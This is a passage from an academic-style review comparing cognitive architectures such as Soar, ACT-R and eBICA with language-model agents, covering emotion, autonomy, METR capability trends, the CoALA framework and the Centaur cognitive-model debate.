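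The agent shows initiative here, but the example assumes that it has an innate and permanent goal of making the boss happy. Samsonovich later criticized other designs for relying on goals of this kind.

The team also proposed tests that would not depend on good vision or language. In one, three gunfighters have one shot each. Each wants to survive, but all three lose if nobody dies. A good strategy is to fire into the air, because a player with an empty gun is no threat and the other two then have reason to aim at each other. In another, the player tries to reach one of two exits before a guard who moves at the same time behind a glass wall. In some rounds the guard is actually the player's own reflection, which copies every move but would not stop an escape. Most students in a preliminary study learned to tell the two apart and beat both within 10 to 20 rounds.

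The team built a prototype of the core parts and filmed it running, which shows that the parts can work together. But the report gives no results for GMU BICA on these tests, so it doesn't show that the parts produce the intended social understanding.

### eBICA and its tests with people

The emotional successor, eBICA, gives every agent and action an *appraisal*, a position on a map whose main dimensions are roughly pleasantness and dominance. *An Approach to Building Emotional Intelligence in Artifacts* (Samsonovich, 2012) introduces the basic scheme, including *higher-order appraisals*, or feelings about feelings, which Samsonovich suggests could explain jealousy and other social emotions.

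Actions change the appraisals of the people involved. In a later version of the theory, if X is the appraisal of the person acting, the new appraisal is

(1 − rw)X + rwa

where a is the appraisal of the action's effect on that person, w is how significant the action is, and r is a small constant. The appraisal of the person on the receiving end changes in the same way, with its own value for the action. Suppose someone with a dominance of 0.5 yields to a rival. Yielding has a dominance of −1.03, so if rw is 0.1, the person's dominance falls to 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 1.03, or about 0.35.

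In the first simulation, agents could hit, greet, yield to or withdraw from one another. Two agents settled into a stable relationship after about 100 steps, with both appraised positively and one dominant over the other. A third agent took a position halfway between them. Groups of four or more kept changing positions. The simulation left out higher-order appraisals, so it did not test the explanation of social emotions. It took its values for actions from a map that a program had built from dictionary synonyms and antonyms, and this map rates "hit" as slightly pleasant.

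Later studies involved people. In *Empirical and modeling study of emotional state dynamics in social videogame paradigms*, eBICA's predictions correlated with the emotions on players' faces. *A virtual actor with socially emotional behavior* compares several versions of the model in a virtual pet penguin, using a study with 20 students, and reports support for the framework.

In *Social–Emotional Conversational Agents Based on Cognitive Architectures and Machine Learning*, Dolgikh, Samsonovich and Tikhomirova combined eBICA with neural networks in a virtual hotel receptionist. They trained one of the networks on 10,000 conversations that eBICA generated by choosing among prewritten lines according to how the relationship was developing. Sixteen students then checked in twice, once with the program and once with a hidden person who typed the receptionist's lines. The students rated the program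 higher than the person for having a personality of its own, and their ratings did not differ significantly on several other scales.

This is weak evidence of human-level social ability. With 16 students, a moderate difference could easily go unnoticed, and a person typing check-in questions for an avatar has little chance to show personality. The study also had no receptionist without eBICA for comparison. Dolgikh and colleagues describe eBICA as a theoretical framework with dozens of specialized versions, so its successes, like ACT-R's, come from separate programs.

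### Whether emotion is necessary or only useful

Samsonovich argues that machines need emotional intelligence, partly because people would not otherwise accept them as equals. Under the *BICA Challenge* in *On a Roadmap to Biologically Inspired Cognitive Agents*, an agent has human-level intelligence only if a human community accepts and trusts it as an equal member. It could show this by winning an election against human candidates, for example. But voters could reject a highly intelligent machine because it is a machine, or trust one that was merely charming.

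Samsonovich supports the argument with a 1944 film by Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel, in which simple shapes move around a square and viewers see emotional relationships among them. He concludes that a machine does not need to look or move like a person for people to accept it emotionally, as long as it shows emotional competence. But the shapes had no emotions, so the film is at least as good evidence that people are easily convinced. This is another reason for caution about ratings of virtual receptionists.

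He also cites research finding that emotions are vital to human learning. That research is about people, though, and a machine might persist at a hard problem without emotions.

The most serious argument that a learner needs emotion is that it must set its own goals. Setting goals does require values, but these could be numerical rewards, with no pride or shame. If "emotion" covers any way of valuing things, such a learner needs it by definition, which gives a designer very little guidance. If it means human social emotions, the argument shows only that they would be useful. They could be very useful, since Samsonovich expects people to teach the machine, and a machine that cannot tell when its teacher is losing patience will miss a lot. In Soar's experiments, using appraisals as rewards helped, but other agents learn without them, which also suggests that emotions are useful but not necessary.

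Researchers could test the stronger claim with three versions of one learner, all given the same teaching. One would have a fixed list of goals, another would generate goals and rank them with a simple score, and the third would also have social emotions. If only the third needed less and less effort to learn each new ability, emotion would look necessary, at least for that kind of architecture. Samsonovich's recent work addresses a different question. *Integrating LLMs and self-regulated learning in cognitive architectures* (Dolgikh, Khabarov and Samsonovich, 2026) applies these ideas to tutoring in essay writing, where the main learner is the student.

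### Langley on concepts, creativity and personality

Langley traces the gaps to the field's origins. Cognitive architectures grew out of theories of problem solving, so their knowledge is mostly about what to do. That suits them to puzzles and skilled work, but not to understanding a story like the one about the man who hints at blackmail to get a raise.

It also makes new concepts hard to form. A production system can combine existing symbols into a new rule, but a person who has heard a few such stories can form the concept of blackmail and then use it to understand a spy novel. Companion's generalizations and the relations that DORA learns are steps towards this ability.

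Creative people can also restate a problem in new terms. Langley's example is the mutilated checkerboard, a puzzle about whether 31 dominoes can cover the 62 squares left on a chessboard when two diagonally opposite corners are removed. Trying arrangements could take a very long time. They can't cover it, because each domino covers one black and one white square, and the missing corners are the same colour. More searching would not produce this insight, because colour is not part of the problem as stated.

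Personality had received even less attention. Langley suggests representing it either through settings in the architecture, such as how long an agent persists with a goal, or through rules about when to pursue which goals, such as helping people in need or getting rich. Sun's account of personality, based on the strength of people's drives, is closer to the first approach.

Langley and Samsonovich agree that existing architectures fall short on emotion, but they disagree about the remedy. Langley notes that relief and disappointment depend on what a person wanted and expected, so an agent has to inspect its own thinking to detect them. This suggests that emotion is a kind of metacognition. Samsonovich wants emotion in every basic process, with goals that arise from the agent's feelings instead of outside instructions. Developers might follow Langley by adding emotion to an architecture that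 already records its goals and expectations, but they would have to redesign the architecture to follow Samsonovich.

### Thórisson and Helgason on autonomy

Most of the functions that Samsonovich finds missing are social. In *Cognitive Architectures and Autonomy*, Thórisson and Helgason (2012) instead consider what a robot would need to explore places its designers had not prepared it for, such as the Amazon jungle, the surface of Mars or the deep sea. It would have to act in time, divide its limited computing power sensibly, learn, and improve how it learns. They scored nine architectures on these four abilities, with up to five points for each. Ikon Flux, which is designed to rewrite its own structure, scored 17 out of 20. Clarion, LIDA and NARS each scored 15, Soar scored 7 and ACT-R scored 6.

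Some critics object that Soar is designed as if it could process everything that arrives from its senses, and that its decisions take longer whenever it reaches an impasse. They conclude that it cannot work in real time. That conclusion is too strong, since TacAir-Soar's pilots kept up with simulated combat, but the critics are right that Soar has no general way to select what to ignore when there is too much information.

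The ranking deserves little weight. The scores are the reviewers' own estimates and include credit for potential. Ikon Flux came first, although Thórisson and Helgason acknowledge that nobody had rigorously evaluated it. It had also strongly influenced one of their own projects.

Their more important argument is that people can't hand-build a system as complex as a human-level mind, and that adding a missing function to a very large existing system is probably impossible. They would rather build systems that organize their own growth. Soar is a partial counterexample, because its developers added new memories and reward learning to a design from the 1980s. Its emotional appraisals are still experimental, which fits the argument better.

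### Work that does not accumulate

These disputes are hard to settle because results from different projects can seldom be combined. Thórisson and Helgason found no mature test that could be applied to all the architectures, and developers had demonstrated them on largely different tasks. Kotseruba and Tsotsos found the same problem in comparisons with human data.

Knowledge also often fails to accumulate within a system. Kotseruba and Tsotsos observe that researchers have studied how to organize and search a memory, but rarely how to maintain a large one, because their agents work in narrow areas for short periods. Early estimates put human long-term memory at around 100,000 concepts. Soar and ACT-R have loaded concepts from WordNet, a large database of English words, and the Semantic Pointer Architecture can represent more than 100,000 of them. This work tests storage and retrieval, but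 a mind that learned the same concepts from experience would also have to deal with errors, duplicates and changes of meaning.

The same pattern appears in research on newer topics. In a bachelor's thesis, Hajdas (2025) reviewed nine studies of moral reasoning in cognitive architectures and related frameworks, and each study used a different architecture. If one program models emotions and another learns well, nobody can tell whether modeling emotions would improve the other's learning.

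### Whether perception is central to intelligence

Langley deliberately leaves perception and movement off the list of gaps because, he argues, rats, pigeons and cockroaches perceive and move in sophisticated ways but are not intelligent. He leaves out gradual statistical learning for the same reason, and expected that improving it would add little to architectures. The success of language models, which learn this way, has made his judgement about statistical learning hard to defend.

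The argument from animals shows at most that good perception is not enough for intelligence, not that intelligence is possible without it. The same argument would also count against memory, which rats have and Langley considers central. A better argument for his view is that people who are blind or paralysed can think as well as anyone else, so no single sense or form of movement is essential.

Thórisson and Helgason take the opposite view and criticize Soar for neglecting perception and action for most of its history. Their robot cannot process everything it senses, so its goals have to influence what it looks at. Lovett and Forbus's work on analogy gives this view some support. Their model sometimes had to regroup the shapes in a Raven's problem, so reinterpreting the image was part of solving it.

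An experiment could test Langley's division between perception and thought by giving one reasoning system the same unfamiliar problems in two forms. In the first, the system would receive fixed descriptions from people who did not know the solutions. In the second, it could look at the original scene again whenever it got stuck. The division would be sound if looking again made no difference across many kinds of problem. If looking again helped even with abstract problems, designers could not leave perception to a separate module that only delivers descriptions.

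### New mechanisms or more knowledge

The critics also differ on whether the missing functions require changes to the architectures. Langley calls this an empirical question but expects at least some of the functions to require such changes. Thórisson and Helgason think most existing designs are the wrong starting point. The Common Model's developers have generally preferred to rely on knowledge instead of adding modules.

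One successful program cannot settle whether an architecture covers a mental function. Soar and ACT-R can in principle carry out any computation, so a programmer could write rules that imitate almost any function in a single task. Better tests are how much the programmer has to write, whether the program runs fast enough, and whether it carries over to new tasks.

By these tests, the answer seems to differ between functions. ACT-R has difficulty using ordinary rules to record its experiences, which favours a separate episodic memory. Langley sees similar evidence in creativity, where two models of insight, including Hélie and Sun's, needed special ways of retrieving memories. Rosie's games are evidence for the other side, because a teacher can add a new game by supplying only knowledge.

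Personality would be a good test case, because Langley's two proposals make different predictions. If persistence is a setting in the architecture, changing it should affect everything an agent does, including tasks it has never seen. If it comes from rules about goals, it should appear only where those rules apply, and experience should be able to change it. Researchers could fit both versions to people's behaviour on some tasks, then see which better predicts the same people's behaviour on others.

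## Designed architectures and trained language models

Language models can now do far more kinds of work than any program built on Soar or ACT-R, although nobody designed them as a set of memories, rules and drives. They are neural networks that developers train on huge amounts of text and then on tasks. Their success raises the question of whether general intelligence needs a designed architecture.

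METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, rates tasks by how long they take a skilled person, then finds the length at which a model succeeds half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) extended the tests to much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. A reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), found that the doubling time is robust, but that systematic errors in the human completion times could change the lengths by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

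Models are weaker at work that depends on judgement. METR asked them to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models are improving at this kind of work too. Faisal reports that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while every model was clearly below it a year earlier.

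Everyday work is also messier than test tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares results from METR's tests with data that OpenAI and Google published about work inside the companies. At an 80% success rate, the task length estimated from METR's tests was 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. This shows how much success on checkable tasks can overstate success elsewhere, but it does not show that METR measured its own tasks wrongly, because the two sets of tasks differ.

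Even with these limits, no designed architecture comes close in breadth. TacAir-Soar needed more than 8,000 handwritten rules for one occupation.

### Rosenbloom's comparison

Rosenbloom compares the two approaches as theories of a whole mind. He calls designs such as Soar and ACT-R *cognitive* and trained networks such as language models *generative*. He judges each approach first as a bare architecture and then as a full system that includes its knowledge. A language model's architecture is the design of its network, and its knowledge is the numbers, or *parameters*, that it learns in training.

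| Criterion | What it measures | Advantage as an architecture | Advantage as a full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | How accurately the theory matches minds | Hard to judge for either | Neither overall, but generative systems are easier to compare on shared tests |
| Lawfulness | Whether the theory consists of coherent, general principles | Generative | Cognitive |
| Usability: completeness | Whether it has the parts needed to answer the questions asked | Cognitive | Generative |
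| Usability: clarity | Whether it is small, simple and unambiguous | Generative | Cognitive |
| Power | How wide a range of abilities or problems it covers | Cognitive | Generative |

In every row except fidelity, the advantage shifts from one kind of system to the other. A few equations can describe the network behind a language model, but the trained model may contain trillions of parameters that nobody can read as principles. Specifying Soar takes a long description or a large body of code, but a person can read the rules it uses. Rosenbloom thinks the lack of readable principles in trained models contributes to their *hallucinations*, false statements presented as fact.

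Cognitive architectures have more kinds of memory, learning and reasoning than language models, but their agents know little, while language models have vast knowledge and few mechanisms. Rosenbloom sees no reason in principle why a cognitive system could not hold as much knowledge, but says that none currently does unless it includes something like a language model.

Rosenbloom's comparison is qualitative, and he helped build two of the cognitive architectures in it. Counting mechanisms also doesn't measure how well each one works. He leaves open whether generative architectures will always lack the missing mechanisms or lack them only because they are new.

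### Deliberate reasoning and learning on the job

He says that pure generative architectures lack two abilities in particular, *online learning* (learning while in use) and the slow, deliberate thinking that psychologists call System 2. He counts searching through possible solutions and reflecting on one's own reasoning as System 2 thinking. He grants that some methods, such as prompting a model to write out its steps, add limited forms of it.

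The reasoning of current models can no longer be described as "limited". Developers now use reinforcement learning to train models on problems with checkable answers, and the models learn to write long chains of reasoning before they reply. They can try one approach, find a mistake and go back. The model reads the steps it has already written before writing the next one, so the text serves as a working memory and the repeated writing as a simple cycle. Success on a task that takes a person about a working week would be hard to explain as a series of immediate reactions.

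Rosenbloom could answer that a network inside such a loop is no longer a *pure* generative architecture. That reply would preserve the claim but make it much weaker, because the loop is tiny compared with Soar's operators, preferences and substates. The reply would also imply that deliberate reasoning needs much less design than the makers of cognitive architectures expected.

Designed architectures and language models are more evenly matched in reflection. Soar's architecture detects every impasse, whereas a language model usually has to detect from its own text that it is stuck. Some agents add a separate check. Among the systems Fan and Lan review, KnowNo asks a person for help when its uncertainty is too high, and Utility-Guided Agent Orchestration weighs the likely gain from another step against the resources it would use to decide whether to continue.

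The claim about online learning has held up better. A model's parameters normally stay fixed while people use it, so a correction doesn't carry over to later sessions unless other software stores it. Agents therefore keep records outside the model. Voyager saves programs that have worked and reuses them as skills. AgeMem uses results to learn which memory operations to carry out. SkVM tracks how its stored skills perform, recompiles those that keep failing, and returns to an older version if a change makes performance worse.

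These agents learn online by the standard the field applies to its own designs, since a Soar agent also learns facts by writing them into a separate memory. They mostly lack a way for new experience to change the broad intuitions stored in their parameters, whereas a person who spends a month in a new job gains a feel for the work as well as factual knowledge.

### Scoring models by human abilities

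Tests based on human psychology show the same gap. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence as AI that matches the range and skill of a well-educated adult. It measures ten equally weighted areas of ability: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning about new problems, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed. These areas come from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a classification that psychologists derived from a century of research on human test results.

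GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. GPT-5 earned all 10 points in mathematics and all 10 in reading and writing. It also earned 7 points for reasoning about new problems, where GPT-4 earned none. Both models got zero for storing long-term memories. OpenAI has since released much stronger models, so 57% is too low an estimate of current ability, though better reasoning alone would not improve the score for long-term memory storage.

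Hendrycks and colleagues regard a very long input text as a way to work around the missing memory, not a replacement for it. They are right that rereading a transcript differs from having learned its contents. An engineer, however, mainly needs to know whether the whole agent can use last month's experience, and testing the model without its external memory can't show that.

The total also lets a high score in one area offset a low score in another. A system with 90% could have full marks in nine areas but be unable to remember anything new, which would make it useless for long-term collaboration. The ten separate scores are more informative, but they measure only what a system can do, whereas the ratings of Soar, ACT-R and the other designs partly reflect whether a mechanism exists. A language model can therefore score well in mathematics without having any identifiable part that does mathematics.

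### CoALA: language agents in the terms of cognitive architectures

Once developers put a language model inside software with memory and tools, they have to make some of the same decisions as the designers of Soar. Sumers, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents*, offer a common description of these decisions, known as CoALA. It has three parts:

- **Memory.** Working memory holds the information for the current decision. Long-term memory may contain experiences, facts and procedures. The procedures lie partly in the model's parameters and partly in the agent's code.
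- **Actions.** External actions affect the world, for example by sending a message or moving a robot. Internal ones retrieve something from long-term memory, reason about the contents of working memory, or learn by writing to long-term memory.
- **Decisions.** In each cycle, the agent proposes possible actions, evaluates them, selects one and carries it out.

An agent that has to repair a program might start with the request and an error message in its working memory. It retrieves a record of a similar fault and a page of documentation, then reasons that the cause could be a wrong date format or a missing file. It evaluates a check for each and chooses the quicker one. If the repair works, the agent stores what it did.

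Sumers and colleagues compare the language model to a set of production rules. Unlike a rule, a language model can respond to almost any text, and it assigns a probability to each possible continuation. Developers therefore don't have to do the laborious work of writing rules for every situation in advance, but the agent is harder to predict and control. CoALA treats changes to the agent's own code as especially risky, since a faulty procedure can affect everything the agent does later.

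Like the Common Model of Cognition, CoALA is a description, not a running program. It helps people compare agents and notice missing parts, but it does not show that an agent with all the parts works better. Its categories are also broad enough to fit very different designs. Fan and Lan make a related complaint about feature labels in general, since a component called "memory" may be a saved state, a log of events, a searchable store or a library of skills.

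### What agents have taken over from older designs

Fan and Lan therefore compare how mechanisms operate. For each one, they ask what information it uses, what triggers it, what it changes and whether the outcome affects its future behaviour. Their review covers work up to 26 July 2026 and uses two separate scales.

The first describes how an older mechanism and a modern one are related. The modern source may name the older architecture as its origin (E1). The modern mechanism may have a corresponding structure (E2), solve the same problem in a different way (E3), or resemble the older one with no evidence of influence (E4). The codes label kinds of relation and do not rank them.

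The second scale describes how much of the mechanism is present:

- **D0:** a similar idea or name.
- **D1:** a function that the agent can call, such as a command to search its memory.
- **D2:** an explicit structure, such as a stored record of the agent's intention.
- **D3:** a trigger that automatically changes what the agent does, such as KnowNo's request for help.
- **D4:** a mechanism that also adjusts its future behaviour in the light of results.

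The next table gives the highest level that Fan and Lan found for each of the ten older architectures, with one modern example.

| Architecture | Its distinctive mechanism | Modern example | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACT-R | Activation governs retrieval, and utility governs action | AgeMem learns how to manage memories | D4 |
| Soar | An impasse opens a substate, and its solution becomes a rule | Reflexion changes later attempts after a failure | D4 |
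| Clarion | Rules and practised skills train each other | SCALAR revises written skill descriptions and learned skills together | D4 |
| LIDA | Information competes for a broadcast | DyLAN learns which agents should join a team | D4 |
| ICARUS | Goals select skills made up of smaller skills | GraSP selects, checks and repairs skills | D4 |
| MIDCA | A monitor diagnoses failures and changes the method of reasoning | AFlow changes an agent's workflow between trials | D4 |
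| BDI (belief–desire–intention) | The agent keeps an intention until there is a reason to drop it | Hybrids of BDI and language models | D3 |
| EPIC | Processing times and bottlenecks limit what can happen at once | AIOS schedules agents' use of resources | D3 |
| Sigma | Uncertainty passes through one graph to the decision | KnowNo asks for help when unsure | D3 |
| Hearsay-II | Specialist programs build on a shared partial solution | AutoGen passes messages and shared state between agents | D2 |

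A high level applies only to the part of the mechanism that both designs share. For example, DyLAN learns which agents should take part, while LIDA selects which information every process should receive.

Only the BDI hybrids received an E1 in this comparison. Most of the other modern systems use solutions similar to those in the older architectures, but with no documented influence from them. This supports the older designers' view of which problems matter, because engineers with different aims met the same ones. It also suggests that engineers can find the solutions without studying cognitive architectures.

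Fan and Lan found five combinations of mechanisms that no system in their collection had put together:

1. **Memory and action.** This is the rule, suggested by ACT-R, for choosing which memories enter the model's limited context. It would also count the cost of keeping each one.
2. **Failure and learning.** This is Soar's whole method for dealing with an impasse, from recognizing its type to learning a rule.
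3. **Competition and broadcast.** Pieces of information would compete for a small shared workspace, and the agent would learn from the results what to admit next time.
4. **Commitment and change of method.** The agent would hold on to its goal until a stated condition released it. A monitor could replace a failing method but could not quietly change the goal.
5. **Uncertainty and resources.** One estimate of uncertainty would follow a proposal through planning, action and checking, and would determine how much effort it gets and when to interrupt it or stop.

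There was a sixth gap, the lack of a complete system for governing skills, until Fan and Lan found that GraSP already had one. GraSP chooses skills according to its confidence and their past success, checks each step, makes a limited number of repairs and plans again if the repairs fail. Some of the other five gaps may close just as quickly.

The levels are provisional because one person assigned them and no independent second coder has checked them. A second coder might disagree about whether a trigger controls an agent or only gives the model advice, and that judgment can determine whether the level is D2 or D3. The review also records the most advanced example it found for each mechanism, so it does not show what a typical agent does. Fan and Lan stress that an absent combination is not necessarily a useful one.

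### Centaur and the prediction of human behaviour

Researchers also use language models in the field's other line of work, explaining human thought. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, trained a language model called Centaur on more than 10 million choices made by about 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. They rewrote every experiment as text, including what each participant saw and did. They then kept the 70 billion parameters of a version of Llama 3 unchanged and trained a small set of extra parameters to predict the participants' choices.

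Centaur predicted the choices of people it had not been trained on better than the specialized psychological models in the comparison. It also generalized to new cover stories, altered tasks and some kinds of experiment that were missing from its training. It covers, in a single model, tasks that psychologists had treated separately, which is something Newell had asked of a unified theory.

In *Not Even Wrong* (2025), Orr, Cranford and colleagues, who include several leading ACT-R researchers, deny that this is progress towards such a theory. They argue that Centaur predicts behaviour without proposing a mental mechanism for it. No serious theory of memory allows memories to become more available as time passes, or lets people remember long lists better than short ones. Centaur could probably learn either pattern if the data contained it. A theory that rules nothing out explains very little,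 a point Roberts and Pashler also made about good fits.

Tests by Bowers and colleagues (2025), in *Centaur: A model without a theory*, support this. Centaur could repeat up to 256 digits, while people usually manage about seven. A model of human memory should fail where people fail, and ACT-R and LISA have built-in limits for that reason.

Researchers can also learn less from Centaur's failures than from ACT-R's. When ACT-R's memory formula did not reproduce the benefit of spreading out study, researchers could trace the problem to the formula's single decay rate. Orr and colleagues ask whether a wrong prediction by Centaur would be due to the training data, the training method, the network or some of its 70 billion parameters.

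They also question whether Centaur does the same tasks as people. In one experiment, 463 participants pressed a button for one colour and held back for another. Centaur received a text that named the colours and gave the response times as numbers. The response time it produces is a prediction of the next piece of text, not the time it took to respond. Nobody has tested whether people given the text versions behave as they did in the originals, which would be worth doing at least for the simpler tasks.

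Centaur's makers also claimed that it was the first model to satisfy most of Newell's criteria for a theory of the mind. Orr and colleagues rated the finished model on the 12 criteria and gave it a "yes" on only three: using vast knowledge, coping with the unexpected and using language. They gave it a "no" on four, including learning from the environment, which Centaur cannot do because it does not change after training. They rated the other five "maybe", "unspecified" or "unknown".

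Binz and colleagues reported that training on the experiments made Centaur's internal activity a better predictor of human brain scans. Orr and colleagues reply that the match requires a separate statistical model for each person and brain region, and that it may reflect only what the task demands. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) argues more generally that similar outputs do not show that two systems use similar processes.

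These objections give convincing reasons to reject Centaur as an explanation, but its predictions still matter. If a model without a theory predicts choices much better than a theory does, the data contain regularities that the theory doesn't capture. Orr and colleagues rightly complain that the comparison left out models built on cognitive architectures. Researchers who work on these architectures could fill that gap by testing one ACT-R model, with fixed settings, on as many of the 160 experiments as it can perform.

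### Three views of what architectures are for

The dispute over Centaur leads to the most modest view, that cognitive architectures are theories of the human mind whatever happens in AI. A language model that solves harder problems than any person does not better explain why people forget names or drive worse while dialling. An architecture can help explain these things because it specifies particular memories, limits and times. Researchers can also change one of these and predict the effect, as when LISA's modellers weakened inhibition to simulate ageing. On this view, the success of language models does not threaten cognitive architectures, but it removes an argument that Newell's followers often used, that building general intelligence would require a theory of human intelligence.

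The second view is that designed architectures have been *superseded*. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that general methods that exploit growing computing power have repeatedly beaten systems built on researchers' ideas about thinking. Language models fit this pattern well. After decades of work, the designed systems still depended on people for most of their knowledge, while trained models gained knowledge, language and then extended reasoning with little change to their basic network. Where agents need extra structure, engineers have mostly found it on their own, and GraSP had already filled one of Fan and Lan's gaps by the time they published. Programs such as ADAS and AFlow now search for good agent designs automatically, so even the remaining structure may not need a human designer.

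Others think that architectures supply *the control that language models lack*. Even a low error rate can make an agent likely to fail at a long task. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time and cannot recover from mistakes completes a 100-step task only 37% of the time. If a control system catches and repairs half of the errors, the figure rises to 61%. An agent also needs to know which goal it is committed to, which of its records it can trust and when to stop. Fan and Lan point out that agents often store this information as ordinary text, which the model may interpret differently the next time it reads it. A rule outside the model can enforce a commitment that the model might otherwise reinterpret.

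The best examples of this view come from robotics, where a mistake may break something and there is seldom enough data for every situation. In *Toward An Architecture for Robots in the Era of Foundation Models*, Sridharan proposes architectures that use trained networks as one tool among several. In one of his designs, logic produces a rough plan, and a second, more detailed level handles uncertainty as the robot carries out the plan. For teamwork with unfamiliar partners, his group combined such reasoning with simple learned rules that predict what the partners will do. He reports better results than leading methods, with 5,000 training examples instead of several hundred thousand. This is good evidence that design can replace data in a narrow task, but it does not show whether design still helps an agent that starts with a language model's knowledge.

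The arithmetic about errors also supports the opposing view. A new model that gets 99.9% of the steps right would complete all 100 steps about 90% of the time with no added control. The disagreement is therefore about whether better models will make designed control unnecessary, and a single comparison with today's best model cannot settle it.

### An experiment to separate replacement from control

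A suitable experiment would put the same language model into three agents with the same tools, time limit and budget. The first would have a plain loop, a searchable memory and the best recovery tools already in use. The second would add one of the missing combinations, such as Soar's handling of impasses together with firm commitment to a goal. For the third, researchers would put the resources needed to design that control into further training or an automatic search for a better workflow.

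The tasks should be long and unfamiliar, with difficulties that control is supposed to handle, such as a tool that fails repeatedly for the same reason, an instruction that changes halfway through, or a tempting side problem. Researchers would count completed tasks, repeated mistakes, abandoned goals and damaged records, and measure the cost. Fan and Lan propose similar measurements and the same strict matching of model, tools and budget. They would reject a combination if a simpler existing mechanism did as well.

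Repeating the comparison with several generations of models and increasingly long tasks would be the decisive test. If the second agent's lead shrank towards zero as the models improved, or if the third agent matched it throughout, designed control would be a temporary aid. If the lead lasted and grew with task length, even the strongest models would lack something that the older architectures specify.
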